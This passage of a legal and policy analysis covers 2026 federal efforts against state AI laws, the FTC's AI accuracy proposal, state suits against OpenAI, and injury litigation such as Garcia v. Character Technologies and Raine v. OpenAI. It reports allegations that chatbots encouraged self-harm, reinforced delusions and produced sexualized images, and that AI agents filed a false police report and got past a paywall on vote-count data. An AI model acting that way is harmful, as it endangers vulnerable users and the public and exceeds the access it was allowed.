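| Make states on that list ineligible for some broadband money | March 11, 2026 | Guidance on the money repeatedly delayed |
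| Begin an FCC proceeding on a national reporting standard for AI models | 90 days after the Commerce list | No deadline until the list appears |
| Issue an FTC statement on state laws that alter AI outputs | March 11, 2026 | Proposed on July 1, not final by late November |
| Recommend legislation to Congress | None | Published on March 20 |

The attorney general created the task force in a one-page memo, the Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). The task force's "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with Trump's policy, so it is separate from the group the department formed in November to police AI misuse. Its lawyers can argue that a state law burdens interstate commerce, conflicts with federal regulations or is unlawful for some other reason.

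The interstate-commerce argument has become harder to win. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The justices held that a state law is not automatically invalid just because it changes how businesses operate elsewhere. A law that favored California's AI companies over out-of-state ones would still be vulnerable, but SB 53 applies the same duties to both.

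The Commerce list was supposed to identify the states that could lose money from a $42 billion program that Congress created in 2021 to extend broadband. About $20 billion was still on hold in June, when the official in charge promised guidance "this summer," according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). In early September her agency said more guidance was not coming soon, as Neenan (2026) reported in *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*. By the end of that month the Commerce Department had repeatedly missed its own deadlines, and senators from both parties were pressing for answers, according to Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026). The delay affected states generally, including those without significant AI laws, so it is poor evidence that the administration was punishing states for regulating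 AI.

Trump limited the funding threat to what federal law allows, which may not be much. The Supreme Court held in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) that Congress can attach conditions to grants if they are clear and related to the purpose of the money. A president cannot add conditions that Congress did not authorize, and in 2018 a federal appeals court blocked Trump from withholding grants from "sanctuary" cities for that reason. Trump told the Commerce Department to explain how differing state AI laws threaten broadband networks, but the connection looks thin, since requiring AI developers to report incidents doesn't change how a fiber-optic cable works.

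The order also covers other discretionary grants. Agencies must consider whether they can require a state to sign a binding agreement not to enforce its AI law while it receives the money. The legislature would not have to repeal the law, but companies could break it without facing state enforcement during that period.

### Colorado changed its law before a court ruled

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was the only state law that Trump named in the order. It covered "high-risk" systems that help decide matters such as who gets a job, a home or a loan. It required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, including unintentional disparate impact. Lawmakers had postponed its start until June 30, 2026.

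Elon Musk's company xAI sued on April 9 to challenge the Colorado AI Act. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company argued the law compelled speech, regulated businesses outside Colorado, was too vague and violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. On April 24, the Justice Department asked to join the case. Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) describes this as apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the December order.

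The department made two equal-protection arguments. It said the act forced companies to discriminate, because a developer facing liability for unequal results would adjust its model by race or sex to even them out. It also said the act permitted discrimination, because it exempted systems used only to widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. In the announcement by the Justice Department (2026), Assistant Attorney General Harmeet Dhillon accused Colorado of making companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology."

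The first argument would threaten much more than AI law. Congress banned hiring practices with an unjustified disparate impact in 1991, and the Supreme Court allowed disparate-impact claims in housing in 2015. But the Court also warned in the housing case that this kind of liability could raise constitutional problems if it pushed defendants toward racial quotas, so the argument had some legal basis. The second argument was probably stronger, since the Court had ruled against race-conscious college admissions in 2023. But even if it had succeeded, Colorado might have lost very little, because a judge could have removed the exemption and left the rest of the act in force.

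The department did not adopt xAI's other claims, possibly because a 1964 civil rights law lets the attorney general join private equal-protection cases about race or sex. Cooper and colleagues point out that the department's complaint did not mention the state act's effects on other states, although Trump had listed interstate commerce first among the grounds the task force could use. The department's announcement did not mention the task force.

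After the department stepped in, xAI agreed to delay its request for an injunction until Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, had finished writing rules under the act. Weiser agreed not to enforce the act against xAI until the court decided that request. If the act had taken effect before that decision, xAI would have had a temporary exemption that its competitors lacked.

On May 14, 20 days after the department's filing, Governor Jared Polis signed the weaker replacement, which relies mainly on notices to consumers. No court had ruled on either challenge by then, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

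The act had powerful critics in Colorado before the lawsuits. Polis and Weiser, both Democrats, had complained that state-by-state regulation would hurt the technology sector. Lawmakers had tried for two years to amend the act, and industry lobbyists had pressed them to weaken it. The lawsuits probably made the existing effort to change the act more urgent. If the legislature had wanted to keep the act, it could have waited for a ruling, and the state had a fair chance of winning.

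### Minnesota's ban on "nudification"

Minnesota passed a law in May 2026 against AI tools that "nudify" people by generating a realistic image of an intimate body part that the original photo does not show. The state Senate approved it unanimously and only one House member opposed it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Companies face civil penalties of up to $500,000 per violation, and victims can sue for damages.

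Musk's xAI sued on July 27, five days before the law took effect, arguing that the law violated the First Amendment. The company says its image generator has strong protections against such images. Minnesota disputes this, and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that xAI's Grok had produced about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children.

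In August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give its view without joining a case. In the filing, quoted in Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), the department cited the December order and warned that excessive state measures could harm national security. The department also objected that Minnesota's definition of an intimate part was broader than the federal one and would cover an AI-generated image of a shirtless man in a swimming pool.

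A state law can usually go further than a federal one unless Congress says otherwise, so the difference in definitions does not establish preemption. The swimming-pool example better supports xAI's First Amendment claim, because it suggests the ban might cover harmless images. The national-security argument is much weaker, since it is hard to see how a ban on fake nude pictures would slow American AI development.

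Judge Donovan Frank refused to block the law on September 4. He found that xAI had waited almost three months to sue and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. He did not decide whether xAI was likely to win its First Amendment claim. Frank noted in the order that Minnesota had passed the law "democratically and nearly unanimously," as quoted in Klasfeld's *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban* (2026).

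MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported that on October 2 the federal appeals court in St. Louis put the law on hold while xAI appeals. The one-sentence order gave no reasons. Judges normally consider the strength of an appeal before granting this kind of relief, so the judges in this case may have seen some merit in xAI's arguments. Nobody outside the court can tell whether the Justice Department's filing influenced them.

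Minnesota presented the law partly as a response to child sexual abuse material. In the December order, Trump had said that the national legislation he would propose to Congress should not preempt lawful state protections for children. That exception applied only to the proposed legislation and did not limit which lawsuits the Justice Department could bring.

In both Colorado and Minnesota, the Justice Department supported xAI, a company owned by Elon Musk, who spent more than $250 million helping Trump win the 2024 election. This is a reason to suspect favoritism but doesn't prove it, because the department was following a published policy against state AI laws and xAI was the company that had sued. A better test would be whether the department gives the same help to an AI company that has opposed Trump.

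### The FTC's theory of implied preemption

The FTC voted 2–0 on July 1 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement about AI accuracy. Its two Republican commissioners argued that a company violates Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits deception, if it secretly steers an AI system toward an ideological goal when users expect objective answers. The proposal names Colorado's revised AI Act as a law that might lead companies to steer their systems this way. The FTC (2026) argues that federal regulation implicitly preempts such a law wherever the two conflict.

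Congress can preempt state law by saying so in a statute or by regulating a field so completely that it leaves no room for the states. Courts also find preemption when a company cannot obey both federal and state law, or when the state law obstructs the purpose of the federal one. The FTC Act has no clause preempting state law, as the commission acknowledges, and states have enforced their own consumer laws alongside it for decades. The commission therefore bases its preemption claim on a conflict between state law and the Act.

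If Colorado did require companies to deceive users secretly, federal law would override the state law. But the FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) accepts that a company may be able to avoid deceiving people by truthfully disclosing its model's aims. A company could then comply with both state and federal law by adjusting its model to satisfy the state and telling users what it had done. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that the commission did not settle when a disclosure would be enough.

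The theory also assumes that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* says this contradicts more than a decade of research. If a lender's model rejects reliable borrowers from one neighborhood because the old data contained few of them, correcting the model could make it both fairer and better at predicting who will repay. In other cases, equalizing results between groups does reduce accuracy, so the effect depends on the system and on what the state requires. Colorado's replacement law mostly requires notices, so it is a weak example of a law that forces companies to change their models' answers.

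*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) is the most useful Supreme Court precedent for testing the commission's claim. Diana Levine lost part of her arm after a clinic injected her with an anti-nausea drug made by Wyeth. She won damages under Vermont law because the drug's label did not warn strongly enough about that method of injection. Wyeth argued that the FDA had approved the label, and the agency had recently declared that its labeling decisions preempted such lawsuits.

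The Court ruled for Levine 6–3. It found that Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without breaking federal law, and it gave no weight to the FDA's declaration. Branch quotes the decision: "agencies have no special authority to pronounce on pre-emption absent delegation by Congress." The FDA had also reversed its long-standing view that state lawsuits complemented its work, without giving states a chance to comment.

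The FTC invited comments on its proposal, avoiding one of the FDA's mistakes. But the proposal shares the FDA's larger weaknesses, because Congress has not authorized the commission to decide which state AI laws survive, and the commission is departing from its past practice. As an example of that practice, Branch cites the FTC's Business Opportunity Rule, which leaves in place state laws that protect consumers equally well or better.

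The text of the FTC Act also suggests that federal and state consumer protection law can coexist. Under Section 19(e), certain federal remedies add to state-law remedies rather than replace them. This covers only remedies under that section, so it does not save every state law from preemption, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Congress meant the act to displace state consumer protection law. Courts also generally presume that Congress did not intend to override state law in areas that states have traditionally regulated, such as health, safety and fraud.

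*Kansas v. Garcia* (2020) also makes preemption harder for the FTC. The Supreme Court held that federal officials' enforcement priorities do not preempt state law, because the Constitution makes federal laws supreme, not the preferences of the people who enforce them. A binding FTC rule would be a stronger basis for preemption than a policy statement, but the commission would need legal authority to issue the rule and probably years to write it.

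The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was still a proposal in late November. Comments closed on July 31, and the Federal Register record gives no effective date. The final version would not bind courts, but it could influence companies, because the FTC proposes to treat undisclosed steering as deceptive even when a company does it to comply with state law. A cautious company might then worry about a federal lawsuit if it complies with the state law and a state lawsuit if it doesn't.

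### Eight attorneys general sue OpenAI

ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were increasingly regulating AI six months after the December order. In September, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to regulate the AI industry while preserving states' ability to oversee it, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026).

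On October 14, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in their own state courts. The attorneys general, all Republicans except Arizona's Kris Mayes, accuse OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe while exposing children to harm and misleading adults. Iowa alleges that the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to hurt themselves or others (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

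OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It also said it wants to work with states on policies that "apply to the entire AI industry — not just one company."

Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, uses Arizona's complaint to explain the legal theories the states share. Arizona alleges that OpenAI made false statements about safety, hid design features that encourage dependence on the chatbot, and released the product without adequate testing or age checks. It also objects to unlicensed medical, legal and accounting advice. Finally, it alleges that OpenAI failed to secure its testing environments and hid the resulting hacking incidents from consumers.

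Some states add their own claims. Arkansas alleges negligence, a defective design and violations of its children's online privacy law, while Montana relies on its general privacy law. The states want civil penalties, the deletion of data and injunctions that could stop OpenAI from testing advanced models until it adopts specific safeguards. Filing separately also lets them put their cases before local juries.

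These lawsuits would be difficult for the Trump administration to stop. They rest mainly on consumer-protection laws that long predate ChatGPT, while the December order targeted laws specific to AI. Many of the allegations concern children, whom Trump had said his national standard should protect. The administration would also have to oppose Republican attorneys general whose voters mostly supported Trump.

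According to Zweifel-Keegan, the FTC reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for information, each more than 50 pages long, on the same day. The demands asked about security incidents, safeguards and marketing. The same agency can therefore oppose a state AI law and investigate an AI company, so a federal campaign against state rules does not imply that federal enforcement has stopped.

The states had recent evidence that this approach can work. In August, Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state over harm to children on Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI may still win its cases, because the states must prove that its statements misled people or that its product caused unjustified harm.

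Consumer law also leaves gaps that AI-specific laws can fill. Arizona can sue if OpenAI made false claims about its testing, but it would have a harder case against a company that made no public claims at all. SB 53 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, whatever they say in their marketing. If federal pressure removed such laws, state attorneys general could still punish many harms after they occurred but would learn about fewer risks in advance.

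### Pressure that works without a ruling

The administration has not won a ruling that a state AI law is preempted. So far, federal pressure has had more effect by making enforcement more expensive for states and less predictable for companies. Defending a lawsuit takes up the time of state lawyers who could otherwise be investigating companies, and a company that expects a court or Congress to remove a law has less reason to spend money on complying with it.

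The deterrence formula applies to states as well. If the 50 states shared the delayed $20 billion in broadband money equally, each would receive $400 million. A state that saw a 5 percent chance of losing its share because of its AI law would face an expected cost of

5% × $400 million = $20 million.

That equals 20 maximum penalties under SB 53. The figures are illustrative, and states do not pass safety laws to raise revenue. But a governor who has promised broadband to rural voters might value the money more than a new AI law, even if the state's lawyers expect to win in court.

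Delay can strengthen this kind of threat because it leaves a state with little to challenge in court. Courts generally review only definite decisions, so a judge may find a state's lawsuit premature until the Commerce Department names that state as ineligible. Meanwhile, the state's legislators have to decide how to vote.

Advocacy groups urged California to turn down $1.4 billion in broadband funding because they feared accepting it would mean giving up state regulations, Neenan (2026) reported in November in *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions*. Their campaign shows how grant conditions can force a state to choose between money and its own rules on any subject.

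There is also good evidence that the pressure has a limited effect. States kept passing AI laws after the order, and Minnesota passed its law with almost no opposition. Threats also become less frightening when officials repeatedly miss the deadlines for carrying them out. The pressure probably matters most where a law already has strong opponents inside the state, as in Colorado, or where a small attorney general's office lacks the resources for a long fight with both a large company and the Justice Department.

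The tools also differ in legality. Asking a court to strike down a state law is an ordinary use of federal power, and the court decides whether the argument is right. Withholding money without authority from Congress would be illegal. If the administration only threatens to do so, it may get part of what it wants before anyone can test its authority.

### The case for one national standard

Trump's complaint about a patchwork of laws has merit. Suppose a company spends $100,000 a year to follow each state's AI rules, and 20 states have different rules. The total of $2 million is 0.4 percent of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, but 40 percent for a startup with $5 million. A patchwork can therefore protect the largest companies from competition.

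How serious this problem is depends on which businesses a law covers. SB 53 applies its strictest duties only to large developers, so it places little burden on startups. Colorado's original act covered many more businesses, including companies that bought AI systems from others, and two of the state's leading Democrats also worried about a patchwork of state laws.

There is a democratic argument for national rules as well. Developers usually sell the same model everywhere, so California's requirements can shape a product used in Iowa, whose residents cannot vote for California's legislators. The most serious risks also cross state lines. A federal office that received every incident report could notice a pattern that several state offices would miss.

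But these are arguments for a national law, which Congress has not passed. Removing state laws first would leave companies with fewer rules instead of one clear set. The 26 attorneys general who wrote to Congress in September also want federal safety standards, but they disagree with the administration about whether states should keep a role once those standards exist.

Congress could set uniform rules for AI and still let states enforce them, as it did for children's online privacy. Under that law, the FTC writes the rules and state attorneys general can sue companies that break them. The same arrangement for AI would spare companies from conflicting requirements and let states act if federal officials did not.

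Congress would also have to decide whether states could demand more than the federal minimum. A bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would preempt new state duties on developers in three areas, though one of its sponsors now wants to let more protective state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast. That change would preserve the strongest state protections, but companies would still face more than one set of rules.

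## Private lawsuits and liability rules

People injured by an AI system can sue its developer without waiting for any official to act. Their lawyers usually work for a share of the award, and a jury decides most of the disputed facts. State law governs these claims even when a federal judge hears them. No president can dismiss such a case, so private liability is probably the part of AI enforcement least exposed to a dominant executive. Congress is a bigger threat to it, because a federal statute can preempt state tort law.

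Two cases from 2026 illustrate this independence. In April a woman sued OpenAI because she feared her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Within days a state judge kept the man's account blocked and ordered OpenAI to hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. In September a federal judge in California refused to pause a proposed class action against xAI by women whom Grok users had depicted in sexual deepfakes, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reported. The Justice Department had just backed xAI against Minnesota's ban on similar images, but that did not stop the women's suit.

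### What a plaintiff has to prove

Most injury suits against AI developers combine claims of negligence and strict product liability. In a negligence claim, the plaintiff argues that the company was careless. Under strict product liability, the plaintiff must show that a defective product caused the injury but does not have to prove carelessness.

| Step | Negligence | Strict product liability | Who usually decides |
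|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | The developer had a duty to take reasonable care | The AI system counts as a product | Judge |
| Fault or defect | The developer took less care than a reasonable company would | The design was unreasonably dangerous, or a necessary warning was missing | Jury |
| Causation | The carelessness caused the injury | The defect caused the injury | Jury, unless the evidence is too thin |
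| Damages | The plaintiff suffered a loss that the law recognizes | The same | Jury, though a judge can reduce the award |

The judge also rules on legal defenses, such as the First Amendment and Section 230, a 1996 federal law that protects online services from most suits over content that someone else provided. A chatbot writes its own answers, so it is doubtful that Section 230 covers them.

Judge Learned Hand gave the best-known test for carelessness in 1947. A company is negligent if

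B < P × L

where B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm that the precaution would prevent, and L is the size of that harm. Suppose an age check would cost $2 million and remove a 5 percent chance of $100 million in harm. The expected harm is $5 million, so leaving out the check would be negligent. Jurors rarely do this arithmetic, but lawyers on both sides argue about the same three quantities.

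In design defect cases, California also lets a jury weigh a product's risks against its benefits. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. This rule could help plaintiffs in AI cases, because the developer holds most of the evidence about how it built and tested a model.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Megan Garcia sued the maker of the Character.AI app in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months in intimate conversations with chatbots that imitated characters from *Game of Thrones*. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had employed the founders before they started the company and later rehired them.

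In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of the claims to proceed (*Order*, 2025). At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so she did not decide whether the app had caused the boy's death.

To decide whether the app was a product, Conway distinguished its design from its content. Courts have generally refused to treat ideas and words, including the content of violent video games, as products. But Garcia also complained that the app did not check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and used human mannerisms. Conway held that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from such design choices.

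The distinction works for age checks but is much harder to apply to mannerisms. A stammer that makes a chatbot seem nervous results from a design choice, but it is also part of what the chatbot writes. A commentary for AEI, a free-market think tank, questioned Garcia's attempt to present the case as being about a defective product.

Character Technologies also argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit, because users have a right to receive what its chatbots write. Conway let the company assert its users' rights but was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. In her view, the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model express anything. She drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Barrett asked whether a person makes an expressive choice when an AI tool decides what to remove from a website.

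The free-speech group FIRE called this analysis "cursory" in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, noting that the First Amendment had barred similar claims against other media for decades. That criticism is somewhat persuasive, because people choose a model's training and instructions, and users find meaning in its answers. But a claim about missing age checks could survive even if courts treated the output as speech.

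Conway found that the company owed users a duty of care because it had released an app with foreseeable risks that it could control. She also let Garcia pursue claims against Google, on the theory that Google had supplied a component of the app and knowingly helped distribute a dangerous product. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

No appeals court reviewed these rulings. Conway refused to allow an early appeal, and in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and with families in Colorado, New York and Texas, according to MLex's *Google, Character.AI settle wrongful death lawsuits filed by parents* (2026). They did not disclose the terms. The Florida court dismissed the case but gave the parties 90 days to finish the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*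 (2026). Conway's order can persuade other judges but does not bind them.

### *Raine v. OpenAI* and the cases that followed

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The parents allege that ChatGPT isolated Adam from his family and helped him plan his suicide. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they bring negligence and strict-liability claims over both ChatGPT's design and its lack of adequate warnings.

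OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reported the company's claims that he had shown serious risk factors for years before using the chatbot and that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. OpenAI also argued that Adam had broken its terms of use. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act," according to ThePrint.

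In February 2026 a California judge coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, including *Raine*. OpenAI's filings in that proceeding describe ChatGPT as a "software-based service," which would put it outside product liability, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In October an advocacy group, Tech Justice Law, filed four more suits that it expected to join the proceeding, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*.

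Other cases are proceeding separately, including one about a man who killed his mother and himself after conversations in which ChatGPT allegedly reinforced his delusions. In April, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause that suit in favor of a related state case and accused OpenAI of "repeatedly misstat[ing] the law," according to Courthouse News. His ruling concerned only where the case could proceed.

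In another federal case, a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI says it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

The social media cases are the best guide to what a jury might do. A Los Angeles judge ruled in 2023 that social media platforms were not "products," but she let negligence claims against them continue. In November 2025 she again rejected the companies' Section 230 defense and sent three cases to trial (Atkins, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*, 2025). The first jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 and awarded $6 million, including punitive damages. YouTube settled another case before the second trial (Claims Journal, *Google's YouTube Settles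 Case Over Social Media Harm to Children*, 2026). AI developers could therefore lose at trial even if courts rule that their systems are not products.

### How weakened institutions could still reach private suits

Officials cannot end these cases directly, but they could make them harder to win in several ways:

| Route | Law it would need | Whether it has happened |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption or immunity | A new federal statute | The White House has asked for one, but Congress has not passed it |
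| Federal filing that supports a defendant | Existing law | Yes, in suits over state AI laws; no known filing in the leading injury cases |
| Government-contractor defense | Existing Supreme Court precedent | No known use in an AI injury case |
| Order under the Defense Production Act | An existing immunity clause | Not for AI; Hegseth threatened to use the act against Anthropic for another purpose |
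| State-secrets claim | Existing Supreme Court precedent | No known use in an AI injury case |
| Pressure on law firms | No law clearly allows it | Yes, in 2025, though not over AI injury suits |
| Executive order fixing the standard of care | A statute giving the president that power | No |

An immunity law passed by Congress would weaken these suits the most, and it would be lawful. In 2005 Congress protected gun makers from most suits over crimes committed with their products and required courts to dismiss pending cases. Supporters of a similar law for AI can reasonably argue that juries in 50 states may reach conflicting results and that fear of verdicts could keep useful products off the market. When Congress limited suits against vaccine makers in 1986 for similar reasons, it created a fund to compensate injured people. An AI law without such a fund would leave injured people to bear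 their own losses.

The Justice Department could file a statement of interest in an injury case, as it did for xAI in Minnesota. The judge would not have to agree with it, and the jury would probably never see it. The filing would matter most on an unsettled legal question, such as whether Section 230 covers chatbots.

The government-contractor defense comes from *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned because he could not open an escape hatch. The Supreme Court held that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government about dangers it knew of. The defense might cover a targeting system built to the Pentagon's requirements, but it would not cover a consumer chatbot, because the government did not specify the chatbot's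 design. Because of the warning requirement, a developer that had told the Pentagon its model was too unreliable for autonomous weapons would be better protected than one that had said nothing.

A president has more control over the Defense Production Act. Section 707 protects companies from damages for conduct that results from obeying an order under the act. In February 2026 Trump invoked this protection for producers of glyphosate, a weedkiller that is the subject of thousands of cancer suits. He could try the same for AI developers by ordering them to supply models for national defense. Courts would still have to decide whether the order had caused the conduct, and an order to supply the Pentagon would not be the reason a company left age checks out of a teenager's chatbot.

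The state-secrets privilege could end some lawsuits about military or intelligence systems. The head of a government department has to claim it formally, and a judge then decides whether disclosing the evidence would endanger national security. After an Iraqi missile attack killed 37 American sailors on the USS *Stark* in 1987, victims and their families sued the maker of the ship's defensive weapon. A federal appeals court dismissed their product-liability claims in 1992 because a trial would have revealed military secrets. Courts could dismiss claims by people injured by a classified AI system for the same reason, whether or not officials were acting in good faith.

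In 2025 Trump issued orders that threatened to cost several law firms their security clearances, their access to federal buildings and their clients with government contracts. Four firms sued and won in the trial courts, while nine others made deals promising a total of $940 million in free legal work. One of the firms that won, Susman Godfrey, also helped lead the authors' copyright lawsuit against Anthropic, which ended in a $1.5 billion settlement. In his order, Trump objected to the firm's election work rather than its AI cases, but a similar order could make it harder for people harmed by AI to find experienced lawyers.

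The threat is weaker for most injury cases. Firms that represent victims usually earn their fees from awards and settlements, so they have few corporate clients to lose and little need for security clearances. Pressure on federal judges would also not affect the many cases in state courts, including *Raine*.

A president cannot change the duty of care under state law by declaring that a company has met it. Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary testing creates no rights enforceable in court, so it gives developers no immunity. But a company could tell a jury that its model passed federal tests, and courts usually treat compliance with government standards as evidence of reasonable care, though not as conclusive proof. Lenient federal tests could therefore make some cases harder for plaintiffs to win even if liability law stayed the same.

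### Limits that exist even with healthy institutions

Causation is the biggest obstacle in many of these cases. A plaintiff normally has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Suppose that 20 out of 10,000 vulnerable users would harm themselves without a chatbot and 30 do so with it. The chatbot is responsible for 10 of the 30 cases, but the probability that it caused any particular one is only

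10 / 30 = 33 percent.

If the plaintiffs had only these statistics, all 30 could lose. Chat logs can be better evidence because they often record what the user intended before and after a particular answer. But a log does not show which design choice produced the answer. As National Law Review points out, even a model's developers often cannot explain why it produced particular words, which makes it hard to prove that a different design would have been safer.

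State law also limits the harms for which people can recover damages. A federal judge dismissed addictive-design claims against the gambling company DraftKings because New York product-liability law requires a physical injury, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. Someone who became dependent on a chatbot but was not physically hurt could have a claim dismissed in New York for the same reason.

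Arbitration clauses can keep a case away from both judge and jury. Many companies' terms require users to bring disputes to a private arbitrator, whose decisions are usually confidential and set no precedent. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 prevents states from banning these clauses outright. In September 2025, a mother told a Senate subcommittee that Character.AI had pushed her family's claim into arbitration and had argued that its liability was limited to $100.

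Arbitration clauses do not bind everyone. Minors can often cancel a contract, and a stranger whom a user attacks never agreed to the terms. Companies also cannot always rely on another firm's contract with its users. In September 2026 a federal judge refused to let Microsoft force ChatGPT users into arbitration, although he dismissed their antitrust claim, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. Arbitration clauses are therefore most likely to block a lawsuit by an adult user who was personally harmed.

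Some defendants also cannot pay. Character.AI, which investors once valued at more than $1 billion, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, citing "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds," according to *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026). Bankruptcy generally pauses lawsuits against a company and makes plaintiffs compete with its other creditors, which is why Conway's decision to let Garcia pursue Google was so important.

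Even the largest developers might not be able to pay for a catastrophe. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion in damage, and its developer has $5 billion in assets:

| | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm to the public | 1% × $100 billion | $1 billion |
| Most the developer can expect to pay | 1% × $5 billion | $50 million |

A developer that considered only liability would spend up to $50 million to prevent the accident, although spending up to $1 billion would be worthwhile for society. Even perfectly independent courts could not close that gap, because they cannot collect money that a company does not have. For risks this large, rules that apply before an accident matter more than damages awarded afterward.

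Other harms have no obvious plaintiff. In their suit against five AI companies, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other nonprofits allege that AI agents sent a false report to the Philadelphia police and got past a paywall protecting Georgia's vote-count data. Each incident wasted officials' time or weakened public trust, but it would be hard to name one person who suffered a measurable loss. The nonprofits still have to show standing, so a state attorney general is usually better placed to bring such a case.

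### Why insurers and investors care about predictable courts

Liability can change a company's behavior before anyone sues, because insurers and investors try to estimate future losses. An insurer can charge less to a developer that tests its models carefully, or refuse to cover one that does not. These incentives work only if careful companies are less likely to lose in court.

Suppose a developer faces a possible $200 million verdict. If courts treat similar cases alike, an insurer might estimate the chance of losing at 5 percent, for an expected cost of $10 million. If the outcome instead depends on unsettled law or political connections, the insurer might only be able to put the chance between 1 and 20 percent, for an expected cost between $2 million and $40 million. An insurer that wants to stay solvent will charge closer to the higher figure or refuse to cover the developer, and a careful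 developer may get no discount.

Insurers have already become more cautious about covering AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability coverage. Insurers are probably cautious mainly because they have little claims history to work with, and there is no good evidence that they are reacting to weaker democratic checks. But doubts about the courts would make claims even harder to predict.

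If investors expect Congress to grant immunity, or the White House to protect a favored company, they also have less reason to ask how that company tests its models. If they expect courts to treat every developer alike, they can treat a rival's large settlement as a warning about their own investment. Each secret settlement in a chatbot case makes that warning less useful, because outsiders don't learn the amount paid or which design choices led to the settlement.

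## Congress's control of money, oversight and new AI laws

Congress can free AI developers from lawsuits and pressure an executive that does not enforce the law. It funds the agencies, investigates officials and writes the statutes they carry out, but almost none of its powers can make an official bring a case. Republican majorities rarely used those powers against Trump in 2025 and 2026, even when he withheld money they had appropriated. Democrats take control of both houses on January 3, 2027. They will probably open many more investigations, but Trump can still veto new AI laws.

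### The powers and their limits

| Power | What Congress needs | How a president can resist |
|---|---|---|
| Fund an agency's work | A statute | Withhold the money |
| Forbid a use of money | A statute | Read the ban narrowly, though courts can enforce it |
| Demand documents and testimony | Usually a committee majority or its chair | Claim privilege, delay, or decline to prosecute contempt |
| Reject nominees | A Senate majority | Rely on acting officials |
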